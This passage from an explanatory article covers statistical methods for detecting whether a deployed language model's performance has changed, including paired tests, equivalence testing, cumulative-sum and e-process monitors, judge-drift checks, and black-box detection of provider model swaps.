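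- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and does reasonably well in both cases.

In simulations with 1 to 20 benchmarks, each of the three methods had a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less. But the researchers report a degradation if any of the three gives a p-value below 5%, which could in theory raise the overall rate to 15%.

The smallest drop the researchers detected was on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where KV-FP8 lowered accuracy by 0.29 points over 20,282 items, with 453 flips for the worse and 395 for the better. The p-values were 0.025 for the pooled test, 0.046 for max-drop and 0.076 for Fisher's method. The researchers treat this as a confident detection, but they tested four variants of the 70B model, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The evidence for a 0.3-point drop is therefore only suggestive, and much weaker than for the 0.79-point drop.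 At this flip rate, a test of the same size would detect a true 0.3-point drop about two thirds of the time.

A significant result also doesn't identify the cause. One 4-bit variant of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers ran the variant in different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the first program. A user of that program would still have had a much worse system, even though most of the fault lay outside the model.

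Testers can shorten a benchmark by removing questions that never flip, since these take compute but add no evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and looked for questions with the same result every time. Removing these cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 89% of the flips caused by KV-FP8 and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. The score on the shortened set no longer measures general accuracy. Other faults, such as a new answer format that the grading software can't read, might also affect questions that the old version always got right, so it is still useful to run the full set occasionally.

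### Several runs per item

McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail result for each item on each version. If each item is run five times per version, counting every run as a separate item exaggerates the evidence. If all five runs in the 1,000-item example gave identical results, the tester would count 300 flips for the worse and 200 for the better. The p-value would fall from 0.028 to about 0.000005, although the repeats had added no information.

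Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each item and use a permutation test:

1. For each item, subtract the new version's average from the old version's, then average these differences over all items.
2. Reverse the sign of each item's difference with a probability of one half. If the versions are equally good, this amounts to swapping their labels.
3. Calculate the average difference again, and repeat the random reversals many times, for example 100,000.
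4. If b of m repetitions give a decline at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With one run per item, the permutation test gives almost the same result as McNemar's test. It also works for graded scores, where it keeps information that a pass mark discards. On TruthfulQA, an 8-bit variant of Llama scored about one point lower than the original. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014, compared with 0.047 when the researchers first converted the scores to passes and failures.

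They also applied the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 24 runs per item. Without any change to the weights, cutting the amount of text the model could process from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered its accuracy by seven points, and the test detected the drop easily.

Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified. With one prediction per task, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging the results of five successive stages of training increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

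### 1,500 items once or 300 items five times?

A budget of 3,000 runs allows 1,500 items with one run per version, or 300 items with five. Miller gives a formula that settles the choice. If v is the average run-to-run variance of a single attempt and k is the number of runs per item and version, then:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √[(Var(dᵢ) + 2v/k)/n]

As in the earlier variance formula, dᵢ is the true change in item i's pass probability. Both plans make 1,500 attempts per version, so run-to-run noise contributes the same amount to each. But Var(dᵢ) contributes five times as much with 300 items, because an update may help some tasks and harm others, and a small set represents that mix less reliably.

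The table assumes v = 0.10, as in a test where 40% of the items pass half the time and the others always give the same result.

| Standard deviation of the true change between items | 1,500 items, one run | 300 items, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 points | 3.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 20 points | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 40 points | 4.3 points | 7.2 points |

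Adding items is therefore at least as good as repeating runs when the aim is to learn about similar tasks in general. Repeated runs make sense for a user who cares about these 300 tasks in particular or wants to know which of them have become unreliable.

A new item may also cost more than another run of an existing one. For the programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, repeated runs become worthwhile once preparing a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating an answer. That threshold applies to the score of a single model. It is lower in a paired comparison, because differences in difficulty between problems cancel.

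If no more test items are available, rewording the prompt can be more useful than repeating it. In an analysis of MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed about 80% of the variance in scores to differences between items. Its plan therefore adds new items first, then different wordings of the prompt, and roughly halves the error compared with simpler plans.

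Measuring run-to-run noise still requires running some items more than once. A tester could run 1,250 items once per version and give 125 of them two extra runs per version, which also comes to 3,000 runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) develops a more elaborate way to divide runs when scoring one model. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 answers per model, the method's confidence intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

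### Testing several metrics

An update can affect accuracy, refusals, response length and cost at once. The simplest way to avoid false alarms is to name one main metric in the plan and treat changes in the others as hypotheses to test later. If several metrics matter equally, the Bonferroni correction described earlier works but is stricter than necessary.

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more changes. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives weaker protection, ensuring only that on average no more than 5% of the announced changes are false. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 5% × i/m and accepts every result up to the last one that passes.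 The table shows all three methods applied to five invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, significant | 0.010, significant | 0.010, significant |
| 0.011 | 0.010, not significant | 0.0125, significant | 0.020, significant |
| 0.020 | 0.010, not significant | 0.0167, not significant | 0.030, significant |
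| 0.200 | 0.010, not significant | Holm has stopped | 0.040, not significant |
| 0.600 | 0.010, not significant | Holm has stopped | 0.050, not significant |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for possible problems that the team will retest. Holm is safer when a single positive result would lead someone to accuse a provider or withdraw an update. The *evalci* software applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison, before anyone selects results to report. These corrections account for testing several metrics at once, but not for repeating a test every day, which needs other methods.

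### Showing that nothing important changed

If the 100 flips in the 1,000-item example had split 52 to 48, the p-value would be 0.38, and the decline would not be statistically significant. But the 90% interval for the change would run from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 1.2, so a team that could not accept a two-point fall would still be unsure whether one had occurred.

To claim that nothing important changed, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin m, the largest change they would call unimportant. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out a fall of m or more and, separately, a rise of m or more, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m. In the example, the lower end of the interval is −2.04 before rounding, so the test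 narrowly fails at a margin of two points.

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on puzzles in Korean and English, treating differences of less than ten points as equivalent. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, although four had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages.

The margin has to be based on the consequences of a change, not on the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose five points because the groups of models it was designed to distinguish differed by 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of three and seven. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from the data, so it claims only to have ruled out effects of at least that size. For a replication with 33 cases, the bound was so wide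 that the paper calls the result inconclusive.

If the true change is zero, the number of items needed for 80% power is:

n = 8.56 × flip rate/m²

Singh's planning formula uses 6.18 instead of 8.56. With 6.18, a test has 80% power to rule out a decline, but about 60% power to rule out both a decline and an improvement. The table uses 8.56 with the median flip rates that Singh found between compressed models and their originals.

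| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Items for a margin of 2 points | Items for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 1,030 | 4,110 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,650 | 6,590 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 3,000 | 11,990 |
| All benchmarks | 12.0% | 2,570 | 10,280 |

The number of items needed depends on how often the versions disagree, so GPQA needs about a third as many as MMLU even though it is harder. If 20% of items flip between identical runs of a system, a two-point margin requires about 4,280 items with one run each.

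Few published claims of equivalence meet this standard. None of the 16 that Singh audited had set a numerical margin in advance, and none came with the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. Singh also analysed 1,707 comparisons from public records and found that about 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

Accuracy can stay exactly the same even when many individual results change. In 145 of these comparisons, both models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the items changed from pass to fail and another 17% from fail to pass. A provider could therefore truthfully report unchanged accuracy even though the model had become worse for a user whose tasks were among the new failures.

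## How can a model be monitored every day without constant false alarms?

A significance test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. Suppose a team runs the test every day on a system that never changes, and the daily results are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Over a year, the team should expect about 18 false alarms. Ignoring apparent improvements roughly halves that number, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is still 53%.

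The team could apply the Bonferroni correction and divide the 5% significance level by 30. With 50 tasks a day and a usual pass rate of 58%, this raises the threshold for a single day from about 14 percentage points to 22, and the true pass rate would have to fall by 28 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Alternatively, the team could test once a month, using all 1,500 results. That detects much smaller changes, but a fault that begins on the second day goes unnoticed for four weeks, and a three-day fault lowers the monthly average by only a tenth of the daily drop.

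### MarginLab's alarm about Claude Code

MarginLab, which is independent of the AI companies, runs a public tracker of Anthropic's Claude Code. Every day, it tests the latest release on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In late January 2026, when the model was Opus 4.5, the tracker showed a baseline pass rate of 58% and an average of 54% over the past month, from 655 trials, and labelled the fall statistically significant. For a single day's result, the threshold for significance was 14 points.

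MarginLab computed a 95% interval around each daily, weekly and monthly pass rate, according to its description of the method, quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. The commenter who quoted it, crazygringo, objected that this seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two numbers being compared. The table shows how much the baseline's error matters for the fall from 58% to 54%.

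| Trials behind the 58% baseline | Standard error of the difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline treated as exact | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| 655 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 250 | 3.7 | 0.28 |

The fall is significant only if the baseline is exact or comes from at least about 6,500 trials, which would take 130 days to collect at 50 tasks a day. The p-value of 0.04 is also uncertain because both percentages are rounded. The unrounded difference could be anywhere from three to five points, which would put the p-value anywhere from 0.12 to 0.01.

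These calculations may understate MarginLab's evidence because they treat every trial as a new task. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, differences in difficulty cancel out. If run-to-run noise also makes up half of the variance, as it did for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the p-value with a baseline of 655 trials drops from 0.14 back to 0.04, although the conclusion applies only to those 50 tasks. Anything that affects a whole day's runs, such as slow servers, would raise the p-value again. The evidence for a decline was therefore suggestive, but weaker than the label implied.

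A baseline that is too high by chance can also cause false alarms for months. Another commenter, eterm, noticed that the graph began on January 8 and asked whether that had been an unusually high point. Suppose the true pass rate is always 54%. A baseline from 250 trials will be at least four points too high about 10% of the time. If a tracker treats a 58% baseline as exact and collects 1,400 trials a month, it will report a significant decline in about 85% of months, although nothing has changed. Collecting more trials each month would raise that percentage.

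A co-author of the SWE-bench benchmark, posting as ofirpress, thought that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. By the ordinary formula, that would lower the one-day threshold from 14 points to 2.5 with five runs or 1.8 with ten. MarginLab estimated that its 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API. At that rate, running 300 tasks five times would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

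The co-author also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of variation. Several commenters replied that a tracker should measure this, because users deal with the same servers. They are right if the question is about the deployed system. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic replaced the model has to separate the effect of server load from that of a model change. Running the tasks at different times of day would help with both questions.

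A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as trq_, then confirmed that the company had introduced a problem in the harness on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. But this problem could have affected at most three of the tracker's daily runs, or about 150 of the 655 trials. To account for the whole four-point drop in the monthly average, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points. Commenters discussed a score of 50%, apparently for a single day, but even three days at 50% would explain less than two of the four points.

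So users had good reason to complain at the end of January, but the tracker's monthly figure is poor evidence of it. The tracker also couldn't show whether the model itself had changed, because it always uses the newest Claude Code release, so the harness can change from one day to the next. Using the newest release makes sense for measuring what users get, but it leaves several possible causes for any decline. One commenter suggested running an openly available model alongside Claude as a control.

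The tracker later moved to Opus 4.6 and published thresholds for three sample sizes, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The last two columns show the results of the ordinary formula at a pass rate near 55%.

| Trials | Published threshold (points) | Formula, exact baseline | Formula, baseline from equally many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| 350 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
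| 1,400 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

### Adding up small shortfalls

A test run separately on each day's results ignores the results from earlier days. A model may score slightly low five days in a row without triggering an alarm on any of them, though the five results together would be hard to explain by chance. A cumulative-sum detector, based on a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the daily shortfalls instead.

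Suppose a system normally passes 29 of 50 daily tasks. The tester allows a shortfall of two tasks a day as ordinary variation, so each day they add 27 minus the number of passes to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the tester sets it to zero so that a good month can't offset a later decline. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches 15. In this invented example, the true pass rate falls from 58% to 50% after day 4.

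| Day | Passes out of 50 | 27 minus passes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 24 | +3 | 4 |
| 6 | 26 | +1 | 5 |
| 7 | 23 | +4 | 9 |
| 8 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 23 | +4 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | +3 | 16, alarm |

The lowest daily score is 46%, 12 points below the baseline, so a 14-point daily threshold would have missed the decline. The detector flags it on the sixth day.

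For a fair comparison, both methods should have similarly low false-alarm rates. On an unchanged system, a rule that raises an alarm whenever 18 or fewer tasks pass in a day gives a false alarm about every 710 days, and the cumulative-sum detector gives one about every 620 days. The table shows the average number of days each method takes to detect a decline.

| True pass rate after the change | Single-day rule | Cumulative sum |
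|---|---|---|
| 54% | 126 days | 28 days |
| 50% | 31 days | 8 days |
| 38% | 2 days | 2 days |

Adding up results helps most with small, lasting declines, since a sudden collapse is easy to detect with either method. The figures assume that the tester knows the 58% baseline exactly, and any error in it adds to the total every day.

The Page–Hinkley test is similar but estimates the baseline as results arrive. It measures how far each result falls below the average of all results so far, subtracts a small tolerance, and adds the remainder to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point so far, which has the same effect as resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

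The monitoring service AI Stupid Level uses this test on 25 models, with separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use, or 75 detectors in all, according to its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*. If each detector ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every day, they would produce nearly four false alarms a day on average. On November 8, 2026, none of the 75 had fired.

For coding and reasoning, the service uses each day's median score, a tolerance of 0.01 and an alarm threshold of 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting five-point (0.05) fall initially adds about 0.04 a day to the detector's running total. Without noise, the detector takes eight days to find this fall after 100 days of stable results. But the service activates a detector after only ten days of results, and a fall at that point takes 16 days to find because the low scores quickly reduce the average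 they are compared with. A lasting four-point fall after ten days would never trigger the alarm, because the total would stop growing at about 0.24, once the average was within 0.01 of the new scores.

AI Stupid Level has a separate hourly test for sudden collapses. It runs two fixed tasks twice each and compares scores from the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with those from the previous week. An alarm requires both a p-value below 1% and a fall of at least 12 points. The 12-point minimum is important because testing 25 models every hour over two periods makes 1,200 tests a day, and about a dozen p-values could fall below 1% by chance. When the service inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 points into its past data, the test caught them all, typically after four hours. This is good evidence that the test detects collapses, but little evidence that it would detect declines of 15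 points.

### Checking at any time

A cumulative-sum detector will raise a false alarm if the tester runs it long enough. An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the tester checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose again that the usual pass rate is 58%, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 50%. The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.50/0.58, or 0.862, and each failure by 0.50/0.42, or 1.190. These are the ratios between the probability of the result at a 50% pass rate and its probability at 58%. If the pass rate is still 58%, the average multiplier is:

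0.58 × 0.862 + 0.42 × 1.190 = 1

The bets are therefore fair, so the capital does not grow on average. The tester raises an alarm if it ever reaches 20. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, guarantees that the probability of this is at most 1/20, or 5%. To see why, suppose the tester stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 20. If this happened in more than 5% of cases, the average final capital would be more than 0.05 × 20, or 1, which is impossible with fair bets that start with 1. The argument holds for any number of bets, so the tester can check after every task for years and the probability of a false alarm will still be at most 5%.

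When the system's performance has really declined, the capital tends to grow. A day with 25 passes out of 50 multiplies it by 1.91. After four such days it is 13.4, and after five it is 25.6, which triggers the alarm.

A test with this guarantee can be slow to detect a decline that starts after a long stable period. On an unchanged system, a typical day with 29 passes multiplies the capital by 0.53. After 30 such days, about four billionths of it remains, and a decline that started then would take another 35 days to detect. The tester can avoid this delay by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls lower, but that turns the e-process into a cumulative-sum detector, with the logarithms of the multipliers as the daily additions, and removes the 5% guarantee over unlimited time. Alternatively, the tester can adjust the bets in response to earlier results, betting little while there is no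 sign of a change. This preserves the guarantee as long as the tester chooses each bet before seeing the next result.

The same method can detect failure within a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a 2025 system in which a verifier model scores an agent's work after every step. It divides the probability of those scores in failed tasks by their probability in successful ones. If it raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, it interrupts at most 5% of the tasks that would have succeeded, however many steps they take. A lower threshold, set with data from past tasks, catches more failures, but the 5% limit then holds only with high probability.

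Human labels are often the main cost of monitoring answer quality. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of them with labels from another model. In an experiment with Qwen2-VL-2B, the researchers added questions that the model could not answer, starting at step 200. The extra labels made the method raise the alarm sooner, especially when they came from a more accurate model. On data without a change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every step. The alarm in this experiment came from harder questions, not a worse model, and a monitor that samples live traffic cannot distinguish the two by the error rate alone.

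### When the judge changes

Many companies continuously score their product's answers with a model judge, whose provider can update it without notice. If the scores then fall, the company may withdraw a product update that did no harm. To guard against this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a randomly chosen anchor, one of the fixed, human-labelled answers mentioned earlier. The answers and their human scores don't change, so any lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

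Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 for general answers and TL;DR for summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with an anchor after every fifth one, and any change in the judge came after item 300. In the "lenient" condition, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge and gave slightly higher scores. In the "strict" condition, the original judge received a stricter grading prompt. Li compared an e-process on the anchors with two alternatives. The first, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, was a test at the 5% level on the most recent anchors, repeated after each new anchor. The second was a Page–Hinkley test calibrated on 60 streams without a change.

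| Dataset and method | False alarms, unchanged judge | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, repeated test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| TL;DR, repeated test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% |

The repeated test's detection rates look respectable only if its early alarms are ignored. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm in all 60 streams, in 16 of them before the judge had changed and in the other 44 after, so an alarm from it is almost no evidence of whether the judge has changed.

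The e-process was slower than the repeated test. On HelpSteer2, it typically needed 498 items to detect the lenient judge and 370 to detect the strict one, compared with 130 and 138 for the repeated test. This delay depends on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the e-process detected the lenient judge in only 7% of streams.

A company also needs to know whether its product has got worse, so Li ran a second e-process on the product's scores. If both processes raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the alarms to a change in the judge, because scores from a changed judge are unreliable. When only the product got worse, the method reported this correctly in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in 2. On TL;DR, it was correct in 56 of 60 streams.

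A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the method wrongly attributes the drop to the product if the alarm from those scores comes much earlier than the alarm from the anchors. In the strict condition on HelpSteer2, this happened in 29 of 120 streams when the method waited up to 50 items for the anchors, and in 10 when it waited up to 300. On TL;DR, the longer wait removed all such errors. In half of these streams, the product had declined as well. The method reports only the change in the judge in such cases, so a company that stops investigating there will miss a real decline.

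The product monitor also had to track each kind of request separately. When Li simulated a decline only in the helpfulness of answers to creative requests, a monitor of average helpfulness across all topics never detected it. Tracking five qualities on six topics requires 30 e-processes, and the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm threshold from 10 to 300 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%. But because the capital grows by multiplication, reaching 300 takes only about two and a half times as long as reaching 10.

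In Li's simulations, an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score because the scores came from a stored set. Real judges sometimes reverse their verdict on the same anchor. A company should therefore have the judge score every anchor several times at the start, or an error in the initial gap could eventually trigger a false alarm. People should also rescore the anchors when the company changes its standard for a good answer.

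### Small batches and fixed thresholds

Some monitors use the same alarm threshold for any amount of data. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Raj Shekhar Singh, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using census records rather than language models. Five detectors checked whether each day's batch of records still resembled a reference set. In the main experiment, every batch came from the reference set, so every alarm was false. One detector, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in the reference set. By industry convention, an index above 0.2 is an alarm.

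| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

This happens because small batches differ from the reference by chance. With ten bins, these chance differences produce an average index of about 9 divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. The monitor checked 14 characteristics of each record, so with 50 records the index for at least one characteristic exceeded 0.2 every day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which accounts for sample size, averaged at most 0.4 false alarms a month at any batch size.

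The study also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed results do not support this. The counts are identical with and without the correction for all three detectors that used it. There were few false alarms even without the correction.

A fixed threshold causes the same problem for pass rates. Suppose a team investigates whenever the daily pass rate is at least five points below an accurately measured baseline of 58%. If the system hasn't changed, the team will still investigate on about 24% of days if it runs 50 tasks a day, 8% if it runs 200, and less than 0.1% if it runs 1,000.

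### How long can the alarm wait?

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring as choosing when to raise an alarm. The tester updates a statistic after each interaction and raises the alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the tester gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The next table shows the trade-off for the earlier cumulative-sum detector with 50 tasks a day.

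| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay after a fall to 54% | Delay after a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 15 days | 5 days |
| 15 | 20 months | 28 days | 8 days |
| 20 | 9 years | 45 days | 10 days |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 makes false alarms about 27 times rarer but only doubles the delay for the larger fall. This is worthwhile if the decline lasts. For a fault like the one in Claude Code's harness, which Anthropic removed within three days, even a five-day delay is too long. At a threshold of 15, the detector would usually catch a three-day fault only if it lowered the pass rate by about 14 points or more. The only way to find smaller short faults without more false alarms is to collect more informative results each day.

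These times also assume that each day's results are independent. Xie points out that this is often false for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers and the tools and documents a model uses change over time. If a busy server lowers the scores for several days in a row, the detector adds the same temporary problem to its running total each day. A team can check the threshold by running the detector on data from a past period when the team has good reason to believe nothing changed, and counting the alarms.

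The best threshold depends on what the team does after an alarm. If it switches suppliers, even one false alarm a year may be too many. If it runs a paired comparison on several hundred saved tasks, it can accept one a month in order to detect real declines sooner. The follow-up test must use new runs, because of regression to the mean. Teams that cannot score enough answers every day can also watch for changes in the text of the answers, which takes fewer and cheaper requests but doesn't show whether the answers have become worse.

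## Can outsiders detect a change without scoring the answers?

A change in a deployed system often alters many answers without making them better or worse overall. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. A model's most common answer to a prompt typically made up 71% of its responses, and the pattern of answers differed from model to model.

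Suppose an update lowers that share from 71% to 40% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 60% to 58%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the first change takes about 36 one-word answers from each version, while detecting the second takes about 9,500 scored answers from each. Gains and losses cancel in a pass rate, but every difference counts when a tester compares the answers themselves, which also requires no judge.

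### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a formal test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as an API and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API in spring and autumn. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or token:

distance = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

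W₁ and W₂ are the average numbers of matches between two answers from the same source, and B is the average between answers from different sources. If both sources produce answers with the same probabilities, the distance differs from zero only by chance. A permutation test like the one described earlier, but with the source labels shuffled, gives the p-value.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against models that used lower-precision numbers or added a hidden watermark to their text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) and flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights.

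Later research found the test less sensitive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it had less than 20% power to detect lower-precision versions of smaller models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a more powerful alternative, but it works only for open models because the tester has to run an authentic copy.

### Log probabilities from a single token

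Sampled text shows only which token the software drew. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. If a token's probability halves from 1% to 0.5%, its log probability falls by 0.69, from −4.61 to −5.30. A tester who counted answers would need 4,670 from each version to detect that change, as calculated earlier.

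Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request several times in each of the two periods.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
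4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
5. Shuffle the responses between the periods to get a p-value, as in model equality testing.

The averaging is necessary because log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero.

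The researchers tried the test on 290 altered copies of five open models. They made the copies by training the models a little further, removing some weights or adding noise to the weights. The table compares the test with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, scored as right or wrong. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher statistic for an altered copy than for a second sample from the original, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

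| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost of sampling every prompt hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | 1 in 1,024, or fewer | $0.14 |
| Scored algebra questions | 0.88 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The costs use GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap widely, so the clearest advantages over the scored questions are lower cost and greater sensitivity to very small changes.

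### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. In total, they observed the endpoints for about 375,000 hours (42.8 years). An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated every hour, would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they calculated S from the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule probably missed many of the small changes the test could detect in the laboratory.

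It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two also appeared on a second endpoint for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate events. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and serve. This seems to be only partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. If the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure were the closed ones, as the counts suggest, closed models had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint a year, compared with about 1.1 for open ones. None of the suspected changes were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

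Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 alarms were real, or what caused them. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict rule makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the alarms, but the alarms cannot show that a provider replaced a model. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

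### Prompts on the border between two answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a test that needs only the output text (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). The test uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

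Low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a tiny change to the model raises one score by d. At temperature T, that token's share of the answers becomes:

share = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

If d is 0.01, the share rises from 50% to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001. If one token already has a clear lead, it wins almost every time at low temperature both before and after a small change, so outsiders can't detect the change from the answers.

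To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties between the top tokens should be rare, but when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding errors and varying server load make the output alternate between them. The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 inexpensive endpoints, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests.

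The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new answers to each. If two tokens are evenly tied and nothing has changed, the three new answers to one input will be identical 25% of the time. This will happen on all five inputs at once only 0.1% of the time. After a change that breaks the ties, the three answers to each input will be identical every time.

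This test had an AUC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine open models, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the test found eight lasting changes. One matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. None of the 37 earlier alarms was confirmed this well, but the other seven changes remain unexplained or only tentatively explained.

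The method requires a low temperature, which some models do not allow, and it fails when the API hides the reasoning that comes before the answer. It also depends on the provider's serving set-up. One search found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API and none through Amazon's.

### Changed does not mean worse

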